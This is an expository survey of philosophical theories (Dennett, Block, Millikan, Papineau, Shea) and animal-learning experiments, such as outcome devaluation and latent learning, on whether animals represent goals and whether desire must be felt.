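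But what is practical depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians might be such good physicists that they could predict all our movements particle by particle. We would be as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers, so we would seem to have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not understand what he had done unless they also saw that countless other movements, by other people, would have affected the market in the same way.

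Dennett also imagines a contest in prediction between a human and a Martian. A woman answers the telephone, confirms that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and tells him to buy some wine. The human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by tracing an enormous number of interactions, including a near collision at a junction five miles away. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

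### Patterns and thermostats

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses an idea from information theory to explain what the Martians miss. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black bars with nine dots wrong, the sender can instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits can locate each wrong dot, so the list takes 90 bits and the rule adds a little more. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description. On his view, talk of beliefs and desires describes behaviour very briefly, with some errors.

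His best example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which one simple rule determines which cells are on at the next moment. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer in this grid, using about ten million million cells. Applying the rule to every cell would predict the grid's future perfectly, but very slowly. Someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could predict the next move in seconds by working out White's best move, with a small risk of error.

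On this view, a thermostat has beliefs and desires too, though very few: it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett admits that the words "room" and "cold" are too specific, because with other connections the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition there are fewer other jobs the device could do, until it would be hard to interpret its states as being about anything except heat. Dennett thinks there is no single point in this progression at which real representation begins. The rat, which smells, tastes and remembers food, is much further along it than the thermostat.

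In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett uses his test for animal goals to separate animals from thermostats. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli, and no single chemical explanation is likely to cover all and only those episodes. By contrast, one short mechanical explanation covers every time a thermostat closes its switch. This is a good reason to attribute a goal to the animal and not to the thermostat. Accepting this distinction would take little away from Dennett's account, since the intentional stance hardly helps to predict a thermostat.

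The intentional stance usually leaves an animal's goal vague, and Dennett thinks it should. People's desires seem more exact partly because language makes us state them exactly. He imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and is asked how many. Someone who orders a particular omelette may have wanted something vaguer beforehand, but once he has ordered it, he has an interest in getting that omelette. This suggests that Annie's wish for a ham sandwich may have become definite only when she ordered it. It hardly applies to Oedipus, who dreaded marrying his mother long before he met Jocasta.

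### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that seems to show that the way a system produces its behaviour matters, as well as whether the behaviour is predictable. The machine converses by typing for up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so Block imagines a large team listing all those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by deciding each time what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it gives sensible answers to anything.

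Block extends the argument to a robot. An intelligent creature could have senses that distinguish only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, and a table could list a response to each. Suppose a mechanical rat runs on such a table and does everything a real rat would do, including finding its way round blocked passages. We can predict its movements from the intentional stance as well as we can predict the real rat's, and in far fewer words than the table contains, so by Dennett's definition it wants food. But nothing inside it keeps track of food or hunger, since it contains only the table and a record of its place in the table.

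A puppet is an easier case. If someone in the next room steers the mechanical rat by radio, the goals are hers. Block says much the same about a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies but has no capacity of its own to make them. Dennett's view allows for this, because we can predict the puppet better once we know about the operator, for example that it will stop when she leaves.

The thinking behind the table's answers, however, may have been done years before the machine is used. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, replies that thinking ahead is still thinking. A navigator who looks up his position in a book relies on trigonometry that someone did earlier. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night composing and memorising witty replies, they would still have been his. So a table of sensible answers is the work of an intelligent agent, even if we cannot identify that agent by looking at the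 machine. Dennett adds that, in our world, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass such a test. The size of the table required supports this claim. If the other party has just ten possible remarks at each of a hundred turns, the table must cover 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The table's size is a good reason not to expect to meet such a machine. The example of Wilde is less helpful to Dennett, because Wilde composed his own replies, whereas Block's team composed the machine's. The example suggests that the team is intelligent, which Block would accept. Dennett also decides whose intelligence it is by asking who did the work earlier, but we can predict the machine equally well from the intentional stance whether or not we know that history.

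### What an inner state is for

Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) set out a theory in which a thing's function depends on its history, and Papineau developed a similar one at about the same time. Like Wright, they take a thing's function to be the effect that explains why such things exist now, even if most of them never have that effect. Hardly any sperm reach an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, since animals still produce sperm only because a few of them succeeded. Millikan and Papineau apply this idea to inner states that guide behaviour.

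Suppose a shortage of food puts the rat into a state, H, that makes it move. In the maze, H leads to a left turn, brings the rat to a corner, gets food into its mouth and pleases the experimenter. Only getting food helps to explain why rats have H. Ancestors with states like H ate more and left more young, though none of them saw a maze or an experimenter. So H is for getting food, and its content is roughly "get food". If the box is empty, H fails to do what it is for, just as most sperm fail to fertilise an egg, but its content stays the same. This deals directly with the missing-goal problem and with much of the multiple-goal problem.

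The answer is incomplete, because getting food also helped those ancestors survive and breed. Papineau chooses among these results, roughly, by asking which one is specific to the state. Survival doesn't distinguish H from thirst and fear, which also promote it. Turning left is too narrow, since H would have led to a right turn if the rat had learned that the food was on the right. H's specific contribution is getting food, whatever the rat has learned about the maze.

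### Reports and directives

A heartbeat has a function but no content, so representing something must require more than having a function. According to Millikan, a representation passes from a part of the animal that produces it to a part that uses it. If the second part can do its job in the normal way only when the world is in a certain condition, the representation *reports* that condition. If the second part's job is to bring something about, the representation *directs* it to do so.

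Some representations both describe the world and direct action. A honeybee that has found flowers returns to the hive and dances on the upright comb. The angle of the dance from the vertical matches the angle between the flowers and the sun, so if the bee dances 40 degrees to the right of vertical, other bees fly 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The dance indicates where the nectar is and directs bees to go there. Millikan calls such signs *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books.

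The dance also shows how a new sign can have content. No bee may ever have danced at exactly this angle for exactly this distance, but natural selection favoured the whole rule that relates dances to places, and the new dance gets its content from that rule. Millikan can say something similar about climbers who planned to reach the summit of Everest before 1953. No such plan had ever succeeded, but the human ability to combine old ideas into new plans had a long history of success.

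The rat that goes left for food and right for water seems to need separate reports and directives. The report represents what is at the end of each arm, and the directive, hunger or thirst, determines which arm the rat takes. The two can also fail separately. If the food has gone, the report is false and the directive is unfulfilled, but if a gate drops in front of a full box, the directive is unfulfilled even though the report is true.

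Papineau uses directives to avoid defining belief and desire only in terms of each other. Like Braithwaite, he holds that a belief is true under the conditions in which acting on it will satisfy the desire behind the act. But he can identify what would satisfy a basic desire, such as hunger, by the result for which natural selection preserved that desire, without mentioning any belief.

### Shea's version

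In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea combines this appeal to history with the idea of reaching one end by many routes. The system must produce the same outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances. Something must also have stabilised that outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Finally, the system must have internal states whose relations to the world help explain how it produces that outcome.

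The rat's hippocampus contains a plausible example. Its place cells fire when the rat is at particular spots. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another, so the links between them correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. If the rat uses this correspondence to choose a route, that helps explain how it reaches the food from different starting points. If a new wall has closed one of the routes, the rat's representation is wrong.

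Shea mainly discusses representations that scientists use to explain how brains work and that nobody need be conscious of. His account gives a principled reason to deny that the table-driven rat represents anything in the way a real rat does. It may reach food in every arrangement of the maze, but it has no inner states that correspond to places and help to explain its success.

### A duplicate without a history

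In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks off and behaves just as Davidson would have. Suppose something similar happens to a trained, hungry rat. The copy has the same brain, turns left at the junction and eats the food. But no ancestor or earlier run explains why it has state H, so according to Millikan and Papineau H has no function and therefore no content. On their view, the copy isn't running to get anything, even though the original rat was running to get food.

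Most people find this hard to believe, and a serious argument supports their reaction. If content makes no difference to which way the rat turns, it is unclear what we explain by mentioning it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. She thinks that the kinds of thing biologists study are historical, so an exact copy of a heart would not be there in order to pump blood. Papineau compares his theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. He does not have to show that every imaginable believer would have a history, just as chemists did not have to show that every imaginable watery liquid would be H₂O. On Shea's theory, the copy has no content when it first appears, but it soon begins to learn from results and to stay alive because of what it does, and its states then acquire functions.

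Dennett's definition implies that the copy wants food immediately, because we can predict it as easily as the original, but he refuses to treat the case as evidence for his view. In *Get Real* he asks whether a creature born to a cow but atom-for-atom identical to a shark would be a shark, and thinks a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. He compares it to asking physicists what they would call something that had the internal structure of a magnet but did not attract iron. If they ever found one, they would have much more important things to worry about than its name.

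This is a fair reply if the aim is to find out what goals are in the world as it is. Even then, function theorists have to say what content explains, and their best answer is that it explains success. Describing the rat's nerves and muscles explains why it turns left, but to explain why turning left worked, and why rats have states like H, we have to mention food. But the copy's first left turn also gets it food, and it is hard to see why this success needs a different explanation.

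### What the frog is snapping at

A frog will snap at almost anything small and dark that moves across its field of vision, and will even swallow lead pellets if someone rolls them past. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues found cells in the frog's eye that respond to such objects. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it may have failed to catch a fly, or it may have succeeded in catching a small dark moving thing.

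The American philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog example against theories based on selection. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies or other edible insects, so frogs that caught such things also caught food. Asking what would have happened in other circumstances does not settle whether the frog's cells were selected to detect food or small dark things, because snapping at small dark things would have done frogs no good if those things had not been food, and the cells would have done no good if the food had been large and pale.

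Millikan determines what the signal is about by looking at the parts of the frog that use it. Swallowing and digestion benefit the frog only if the thing swallowed is food, whatever its colour, so she concludes that the signal is about food. Karen Neander also bases content on function, but she looks at the parts that produce the signal. Their function is to respond to certain visible features, which neuroscientists cite when they explain how the frog finds prey. On her view, the signal is about those features, so a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly even though it isn't food. Papineau doubts that the frog's signal has an exact content, because he thinks definite content requires separate beliefs and desires, which a creature as simple as a frog may not have.

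Separating the report from the directive makes the disagreement less troubling. Neander's answer is plausible for the content of the frog's visual report, and Millikan's is plausible for what the snap is supposed to achieve, since frogs gained nothing from catching dark things they could not digest. We could then say that the frog correctly registers a small dark thing but fails to get food. But this assumes that the frog has something like a separate directive, which Papineau doubts. Millikan complained in 2024 that the literature on the frog was far too large and gave a distorted picture of her theory.

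### Is there a fact beyond prediction?

Dennett accepts that some questions about people may have no answer too. *Real Patterns* describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and each makes some wrong predictions, which they treat as noise. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones does not. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. But Jones may have been right at other times when Brown was wrong, such as about whether she would order steak or lobster, and in the long run they may predict her equally well. Dennett thinks that nothing further would then settle which of them had described her real beliefs and desires.

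One objection is that Ella's brain must have settled whether she intended to die before she acted. Dennett grants that in the last moments the evidence would favour Brown, but says that to find such evidence earlier we would have to leave the intentional stance and look at how Ella works inside. A function theorist will see no reason to avoid this. If Ella had a state whose function was to bring about her death, and it guided what she did, Brown was right about her intention and Jones was wrong, however often Jones predicted her behaviour correctly. This is the more natural view of Ella, but it will be hard to apply, because the function of a new human intention depends on how the brain combines older states, which nobody yet understands in enough detail.

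Dennett tests these theories with another example, from a 1987 essay. A drinks machine in the United States enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Its owner sends it to Panama because it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a local coin of the same size and weight. The machine works exactly as before, so its behaviour cannot settle what the state represents. Yet the state now seems to represent a different coin, and an American quarter would now trigger it by mistake. Function theorists can say that there is a fact about which coin the state represents, and that it depends on the job for which someone chose the machine. Dennett agrees that the job matters, but he sees no exact moment at which the content must change, and he thinks that the functions of our own states are no more definite.

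The two approaches mostly agree about the rat. Its behaviour is easiest to predict if we suppose that it wants food, and rats have states like H because such states helped their ancestors get food. The approaches disagree about the mechanical rat that runs on a table. If prediction is all that matters, it has the same goal as the real rat, but a function theorist needs to know what is going on inside each of them before saying that they share a goal.

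## Experiments on whether animals represent outcomes

If an internal state that represents food guides a rat's behaviour, then changing how much the rat values the food should change what it does, even when no food is present. Researchers need this indirect test because nobody can yet identify such a state by examining the rat's brain. Experiments from around 1930 came close to testing the prediction, and in 1981 two psychologists at Cambridge published a version that became the standard test.

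### Lettuce under the cup

Hull tried to derive from his postulates the refusal of lettuce by O. L. Tinklepaugh's monkeys, but the monkeys did more than refuse it. In experiments published in 1928, Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put food under one of two cups, hid the cups behind a board, waited, and then let her choose. On some trials he put banana under the cup and secretly replaced it with lettuce while the cups were hidden.

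Tinklepaugh describes how one monkey ran to the right cup, lifted it and reached out, but dropped her hand before it touched the lettuce. She looked round the cup and behind the board, examined the cup inside and out, and sometimes shrieked at the people in the room. Then she walked off and left the lettuce on the floor, although she normally ate lettuce when she had seen him hide it.

The monkey's searching is better evidence of representation than her refusal of the lettuce. A frustrated eating response could put a monkey off her food, as Hull proposed, but it does not explain why she looked behind the board. She seems to have been looking for something that was not there, but it is less clear whether she expected banana in particular or just something nicer than lettuce. Tinklepaugh could have tested this by replacing the banana with another food she liked equally well.

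### Ten days without food

In 1930 Tolman and his student Charles Honzik reported an experiment on *latent learning*, learning that does not show in behaviour until the animal has a use for it. They ran hungry rats through a maze with fourteen T-shaped junctions once a day for seventeen days. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. A third group found none for the first ten days and then found it every day.

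The food could not have affected the run on day 11, because the rats reached it only at the end. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food there all along, and it soon made slightly fewer. The third group had evidently learned much of the layout during the ten days without food.

In an autobiographical sketch that Ritchie (1964) reprints in *Edward Chace Tolman*, Tolman calls the latent-learning studies begun by Hugh Blodgett the "original crucial experiments" for his view that learning is cognitive. He could not see how a pleasure that was already over could act backward to strengthen whichever brain connections had been active last.

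The result leaves open whether learning needs some reward. The unfed rats improved a little over the first ten days, and the experimenters may have been rewarding them by taking them out of the maze. Hull later revised his theory so that the amount of reward affected how vigorously an animal used its habits rather than how strongly it formed them, which allows for a sudden improvement. The experiment is also better evidence that rats learn where passages lead than that they represent food.

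It is not clear that Tolman thought rats have inner pictures of the maze. Ritchie notes that the purposes and expectations Tolman ascribed to animals were different ways of behaving, not different inner events. Delmore (2025) similarly argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps continued a debate among behaviourists, although philosophers and psychologists usually read it as a turn from behaviourism to representation. In the sketch, however, Tolman grants that every theory, including his own, assumes something about what its inner states are like.

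### Dickinson's two criteria

The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson defined goal-directed action as requiring two representations, one of the causal relation between the act and its outcome, and one of the outcome's current value to the animal. Together, these must make the act a sensible way to get the outcome. Butterfill (2022) quotes the definition in *Lecture 02*, a set of notes on philosophy and behavioural science.

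This gives two criteria that an experimenter can check:

- The act depends on the animal's knowledge that it causes the outcome. If the act stops causing the outcome and the animal has a chance to find this out, it should act less.
- The act depends on the outcome's present value. If the animal stops wanting the outcome, it should act less, even before the act has led to anything bad.

Some behaviour that looks purposive fails the first criterion. A chick that runs to its food from any side of a farmyard, and goes round obstacles, is both plastic and persistent. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an alley where the food moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so the food got further away when a chick ran towards it and caught up when the chick walked away. The chicks kept chasing the food despite long training, so their running did not depend on what it achieved.

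### Making a food unwanted

*Outcome devaluation* tests the second criterion. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did it with hungry rats in three stages:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whatever they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session.
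2. The experimenters gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and the other half an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to inject lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea, after the rat has eaten.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

In both experiments, rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

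The design depends on withholding food in the third stage. If the lever had still delivered food, the disgusting result of each press could have weakened pressing, as Skinner would expect. Without food, the rats had to combine two things they had learned at different times: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now nasty.

The free food also controls for other effects of illness, which might make rats sluggish, or suspicious of any box where they have eaten the food that made them ill. Both groups had eaten both foods and developed an aversion to one, so these effects should have been similar in both. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

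Later experimenters often train each rat to press two levers that produce different foods, then let it eat its fill of one food just before the test. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016) used this method with thirty rats. During a five-minute test in which neither lever produced food, the rats pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten less than the other lever. If the meal had no effect, a difference this clear would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. A general loss of appetite cannot explain the result, because the same rat favoured one lever over the other in the same five minutes. Some of the rats had received cocaine earlier, but this had no detectable effect.

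However, rats in these experiments rarely stop pressing altogether. Butterfill presents this as a puzzle. A *habit* here is a link between a situation and a movement that reward has strengthened, as in Thorndike's theory, without any representation of the reward. It would therefore be odd for devaluation to reduce the pressing if habit controlled it. But if the rat's goal controlled it, it would be odd for any pressing to remain. Butterfill's solution is that both control it at once.

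Another possibility is that the food has kept some of its value. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) argues that many devaluation treatments are weak or incomplete. In one study it discusses, smokers who had just had a cigarette still put over 40 per cent of their effort into earning tobacco. This could be a sensible choice, since smokers know they will want another cigarette later. Similarly, a rat that presses for poisoned food can still refuse to eat it. If an animal keeps pressing after devaluation, this is therefore weaker evidence of habit than stopping would be of goal-directed action.

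### Breaking the link between act and outcome

For the first criterion, an experimenter leaves the food as attractive as before and makes pressing useless. The relevant quantity is how much pressing raises the chance of food:

Δ*P* = *P*(food, given a press) − *P*(food, given no press)

Suppose that food arrives with probability 0.05 in any second when the rat presses the lever, and never otherwise, so Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free food with probability 0.05 in every second without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero. Presses still bring food as often as before, but the rat would get just as much food without pressing.

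In 1980 Lynn Hammond reported that thirsty rats pressed much less for water once free water had made pressing pointless. The free water could also have reduced pressing by rewarding whatever else the rats were doing, or by keeping them busy drinking. Later studies therefore trained rats to perform two actions that earned different foods, then gave one of the foods free. The rats cut down more on the action that earned that food. Interruptions from eating wouldn't explain this difference, because they would affect both actions equally. But the rats could have tired of the free food, so the result is most convincing if it persists the next day in a test without food.

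### When practice removes the effect

In 1982 Christopher Adams, who had worked with Dickinson on the first experiment, found that its result depended on how much training the rats had. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses before he devalued it pressed less afterwards, but rats that had earned food with 500 presses kept pressing. The rats with more training seem to have pressed out of habit, like the man who drives to his old office.

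Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats form habits because they stop experiencing a connection between how much they press and how much they eat, not because of the number of presses. A well-trained rat presses at a high and steady rate, so it hardly ever finds out what happens when it presses less. He supported this with evidence that rats form habits sooner if the experimenter keeps that connection weak from the start, for example by making food available only at certain intervals, so that pressing faster earns very little more.

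A 2011 study of children by Ulrike Klossek and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They taught three- and four-year-olds two actions, each of which played a different video clip. During training, some children could always choose between the actions, while others had only one available at a time. Both groups performed each action equally often. The experimenters then showed one clip until the children tired of it. Afterwards, the children who had been given a choice preferred the action that played the other clip, while the others performed both actions equally often.

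A calculation shows what a habit lacks. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) models a simplified task in which pressing and then visiting the food tray earns a reward of 1, which becomes −1 when the experimenter poisons the food. Suppose that pressing always leads to the food. A goal-directed system works out the value of pressing from two separate pieces of information:

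before poisoning: 1 × 1 = 1

after poisoning: 1 × (−1) = −1

The first number in each line is the chance that pressing leads to food, and the second is the value of the food. A habitual system stores only the answer learned from past experience, which is 1. It keeps no record of which food produced this number, so the number doesn't change as soon as that food loses its value. The animal must press and experience the result a few times before the number falls. In the model, the goal-directed calculation takes longer, so the animal benefits from using it only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the delay.

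Behaviour usually starts out goal-directed and later becomes habitual, but not always. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats were sensitive to devaluation after sixteen training sessions but not after two or eight. They may have learned first that pressing was generally worthwhile, and only later what it produced. If so, an animal can ignore an outcome's value either out of habit or because it does not yet know enough about the outcome.

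### Damage to the cortex and striatum

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) damaged one of two neighbouring areas at the front of rats' brains, the *prelimbic* or the *infralimbic* cortex. They trained each rat briefly to press a lever for one food and for much longer to press a lever for another, then tested how devaluing each food affected pressing for it.

| Damage | After short training | After long training |
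|---|---|---|
| None | presses less | keeps pressing |
| Prelimbic | keeps pressing | keeps pressing |
| Infralimbic | presses less | presses less |

The damaged rats could all still press levers, but the damage changed what their pressing depended on. Rats without a prelimbic cortex acted as if out of habit from the start, and rats without an infralimbic cortex never seemed to form a habit.

The striatum, a structure deeper in the brain that receives connections from the cortex, divides in a similar way. Henry Yin and colleagues found in 2004 and 2005 that damage near the middle of a rat's upper striatum removes sensitivity to devaluation, while damage towards the outer side preserves it in rats that would otherwise have formed habits. Rats given repeated doses of amphetamine form habits unusually early, but *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013) reports that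 a drug blocking one type of dopamine receptor during training kept them sensitive to the food's value.

Rats seem to retain what they know about the food even after long training. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily silenced the infralimbic cortex of highly trained rats, their lever pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. Mark Bouton and colleagues later restored this sensitivity just by giving rats an unexpected food or testing them in a different box.

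These results give a physiological account of purpose that still relies on representation. Researchers cannot describe what the prelimbic cortex contributes without mentioning the rat's knowledge of what pressing produces. However, they have not found this knowledge stored there. Sean Ostlund and Bernard Balleine reported in 2005 that rats were still sensitive to devaluation when this area was damaged after training. The area seems to help rats learn what their actions lead to, and some other part of the brain then seems to store and use that knowledge.

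### Can simple associations explain it?

Hull's explanation of devaluation, that the sight of the lever triggers a fragment of gagging, works less well when two levers produce different foods, unless each lever triggers its own fragment. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues replaced the two levers with a single pole, which rats pushed to the left for one food and to the right for another. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that produced it. The pole looked the same whichever way a rat was about to push it, so a fragment of gagging triggered by the sight of the pole should have weakened both movements.

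A follower of Hull could now say that the feel of starting to push left triggers the fragment. On this account, an early part of the act evokes a state specific to the food it produces, and the current value of that food determines whether the act continues. This process is associative, but it also represents the outcome. Association in this sense is a theory of how the rat's representations are connected, so it is compatible with the claim that the rat has them.

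Heyes, in *Simple minds* (2012), warns against overlooking associative learning as an explanation of complex behaviour, but also against assuming that an associative explanation is always better than a more cognitive one. The results of the devaluation test match the predictions of an account that links movements with outcomes, but not those of an account that links only situations with movements, so choosing between the two doesn't require a principle of simplicity.

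A harder question is whether the association amounts to knowledge that pressing *causes* food. A link between the thought of pressing and the thought of food would be the same if food caused pressing. In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tried to show that rats can distinguish causes from events that merely occur together. Their rats learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, that it came before food. When the rats later heard the tone alone, they looked for food, as if they had inferred that the light had been on. When they produced the tone by pressing a lever, they looked less, as they should if they knew that the press and not the light had caused it. The experiment is much less decisive because, as Dominic Dwyer and colleagues objected in 2009, a rat busy with a lever has less opportunity to look in the food tray.

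### Belief and desire in a rat

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued that an act can be attributed to a belief and a desire if it passes both the contingency and devaluation tests. On this account, the animal acts because it believes the act will bring about some outcome and wants that outcome. If so, changing either state should change the act. A contingency test changes the belief, and devaluation changes the desire. They thought that watching animals in the wild could not usually justify the attribution, since a chick approaching food looks as purposive as a rat pressing a lever.

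Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied in 1995 on behalf of field biologists who study animal minds. They argued that an observer can sometimes see an animal cope with natural changes in what its actions achieve, even when researchers cannot give it lithium chloride. This is fair, though such changes rarely separate the explanations as cleanly as an experiment does.

An animal that fails the tests may still have beliefs and desires. The man driving to his old office wants to get to work and knows where his new office is, yet his driving that morning would fail the devaluation test. Heyes and Dickinson can accept this because their criteria apply to particular acts, not to whole creatures. By the same reasoning, the chicks in the alley might have had beliefs and desires that controlled something other than running to food.

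Passing the tests is better evidence of a minimal sort of belief and desire than of the human sort. The rat shows only that it can combine two pieces of information about one food, whereas a human belief, such as Oedipus's belief that Jocasta was a stranger, can combine with indefinitely many others. The rat's ability will not satisfy someone who reserves the word "belief" for states that enter into every kind of reasoning, but it meets Dickinson's definition and the definition of a representation that can occur when its object is absent.

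### People who did not form habits

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that overtraining affects people as it does rats. Their volunteers learned to press buttons for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through longer training. Across several tasks, people with more practice were no less sensitive to the outcome's value than people with less. Four laboratories led by Eva Pool made another attempt, with plans registered in advance, and in 2022 reported no overall effect of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with little emotional stress did become less sensitive with practice, whereas highly stressed people were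 insensitive from the start, but the researchers had not predicted this pattern.

People have habits outside the laboratory. Butterfill cites a study in a cinema, where people who usually ate popcorn at films ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. Habits may not show in laboratory tasks because people have too much time to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise for days which key to press for each symbol, then swapped some of the keys. The volunteers pressed the new key when they had enough time, but often pressed the old one when they had to answer within a fraction of a second.

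Somebody who stops pressing for a snack she no longer wants is acting on what the snack is worth to her, so none of this counts against representation in people. But it weakens the case for calling an act a habit just because devaluation failed to change it. A volunteer may press for an unwanted snack because she thinks the experimenter expects it, which would be goal-directed behaviour with a different goal.

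### What the rat's state is about

Devaluation helps with the multiple-goal problem. If a rat presses a lever less only when the food it earns has become unpleasant, it was pressing partly to get that food, and not to satisfy the experimenter. The food can also be absent throughout the test, so the result does not depend on signals from the goal.

The content of the representation remains fairly coarse. When a rat stops pressing a lever that once produced sugary pellets, its state might be about those pellets, food with that flavour, or the flavour itself. An experimenter could narrow this down by changing the flavour but not the nourishment, though at some point there may be nothing more to find out, as with the salmon and the smell of its stream. A mechanical rat running on Block's enormous lookup table would also pass both tests if its makers had listed the right responses. The brain studies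 help to rule out such a table in real rats, because brain damage can remove the effect of the food's value and leave the pressing intact.

The tests leave open whether the rat feels anything. Dickinson's definition mentions representations of cause and value, and counting presses cannot show whether the thought of the food now disgusts the rat or the food's value has changed without any feeling. Butterfill warns against assuming that consciousness has a role in choosing or performing actions, and cites the psychologist Bernhard Hommel, who doubts that it helps to control people's actions as they happen. There is still reason to look further, because *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, 1995) confirmed that making a hungry rat less hungry does not reduce its pressing for a food unless it has already eaten that food when less hungry.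 The rat apparently has to taste the food when less hungry before its pressing reflects the food's new value.

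## Whether a desire must be felt

We can establish that a rat passes the devaluation test without knowing whether it feels any desire. Some writers hold that a rat that feels no desire has no purpose, even if it passes the test.

In his 1969 article *Purpose without Consciousness: A Contradiction*, the American psychologist Edwin Locke reserved the word "purpose" for goals that living things hold consciously. He had his own evidence that conscious aims affect behaviour. In the experiments he is best known for, people who accepted a specific, difficult goal got more done than people who had only agreed to do their best.

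If purpose without consciousness is a contradiction, like a married bachelor, we should be able to see this without experiments. The best argument that it is a contradiction starts from how we get the idea of purpose. We first learn what purposes are by having them, and we say that a torpedo "seeks" a ship because its track resembles that of someone who wants to get there. A definition based on the track alone therefore leaves out the desire that made the person's movement a case of seeking.

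But concepts often apply beyond the cases from which people learned them. People first knew heat by feeling it, yet the sun would be hot even if nobody could feel anything. Locke's defenders can answer that physicists discovered what the sun and a warm hand have in common, whereas nobody has shown that the rat's inner state is the same sort of thing as human desire. They must also accept that a climber keeps her goal of reaching the summit while she sleeps in her tent. They can do so by defining a consciously held goal as one she would acknowledge when awake, but then she can have the goal while feeling nothing.

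### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas had given the view a deeper basis in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He thought Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had confused serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the sailors who fire it. If it misses, they are disappointed, but nothing has gone wrong for the torpedo.

Jonas argued that an animal has purposes of its own only if it needs something and feels the need. Senses and muscles connected by feedback are not enough. He traced need to metabolism. A machine still exists when someone switches it off, but an organism must keep taking in and using material or it dies. Its existence therefore depends on what it does, and an animal feels this as hunger or fear.

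This explains why the torpedo seems to lack something that the rat has, even if both correct their course equally well. But an organism may have needs without feelings. A bean plant must keep its metabolism going, and few people think it feels thirst. A person can also pursue a goal that opposes his bodily needs, as a hunger striker does. The natural explanation for why the strike is still his own purpose is that he cares about it, so Jonas's argument depends more on the appeal to feeling than on the appeal to metabolism. Someone who thinks need is enough for purpose could accept Bedau's view that a goal requires a beneficiary, which may be a plant.

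### When the dispute is about more than a word

Tolman could leave the word "purpose" to Locke and use another word for what he found in rats. Every prediction about mazes would stay the same, and it is hard to see what either man would lose, so to that extent the dispute is about words.

Whether a desire must be felt is more than a verbal question if we are asking how to treat a creature, since frustrating a felt want may hurt someone, while stopping a torpedo from reaching its target does not hurt the torpedo. It is also more than verbal if a desire could not have its content without consciousness, as the American philosopher John Searle argued in 1990. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, although water is H₂O. Searle held that a purely behavioural or neural description of her does not settle which of these she wants, and that the difference lies in how things seem to her. He concluded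 that an unconscious state is a desire only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious.

Function theorists can reply that a woman who wants water but has never heard of hydrogen has a state that will combine with her beliefs about taps but not with any belief about molecules. That seems to distinguish wanting water from wanting H2O without mentioning how anything seems to her, much as the messenger's effect on Oedipus helped to show which marriage he intended. Searle would say that this reply assumes beliefs whose content raises the same problem.

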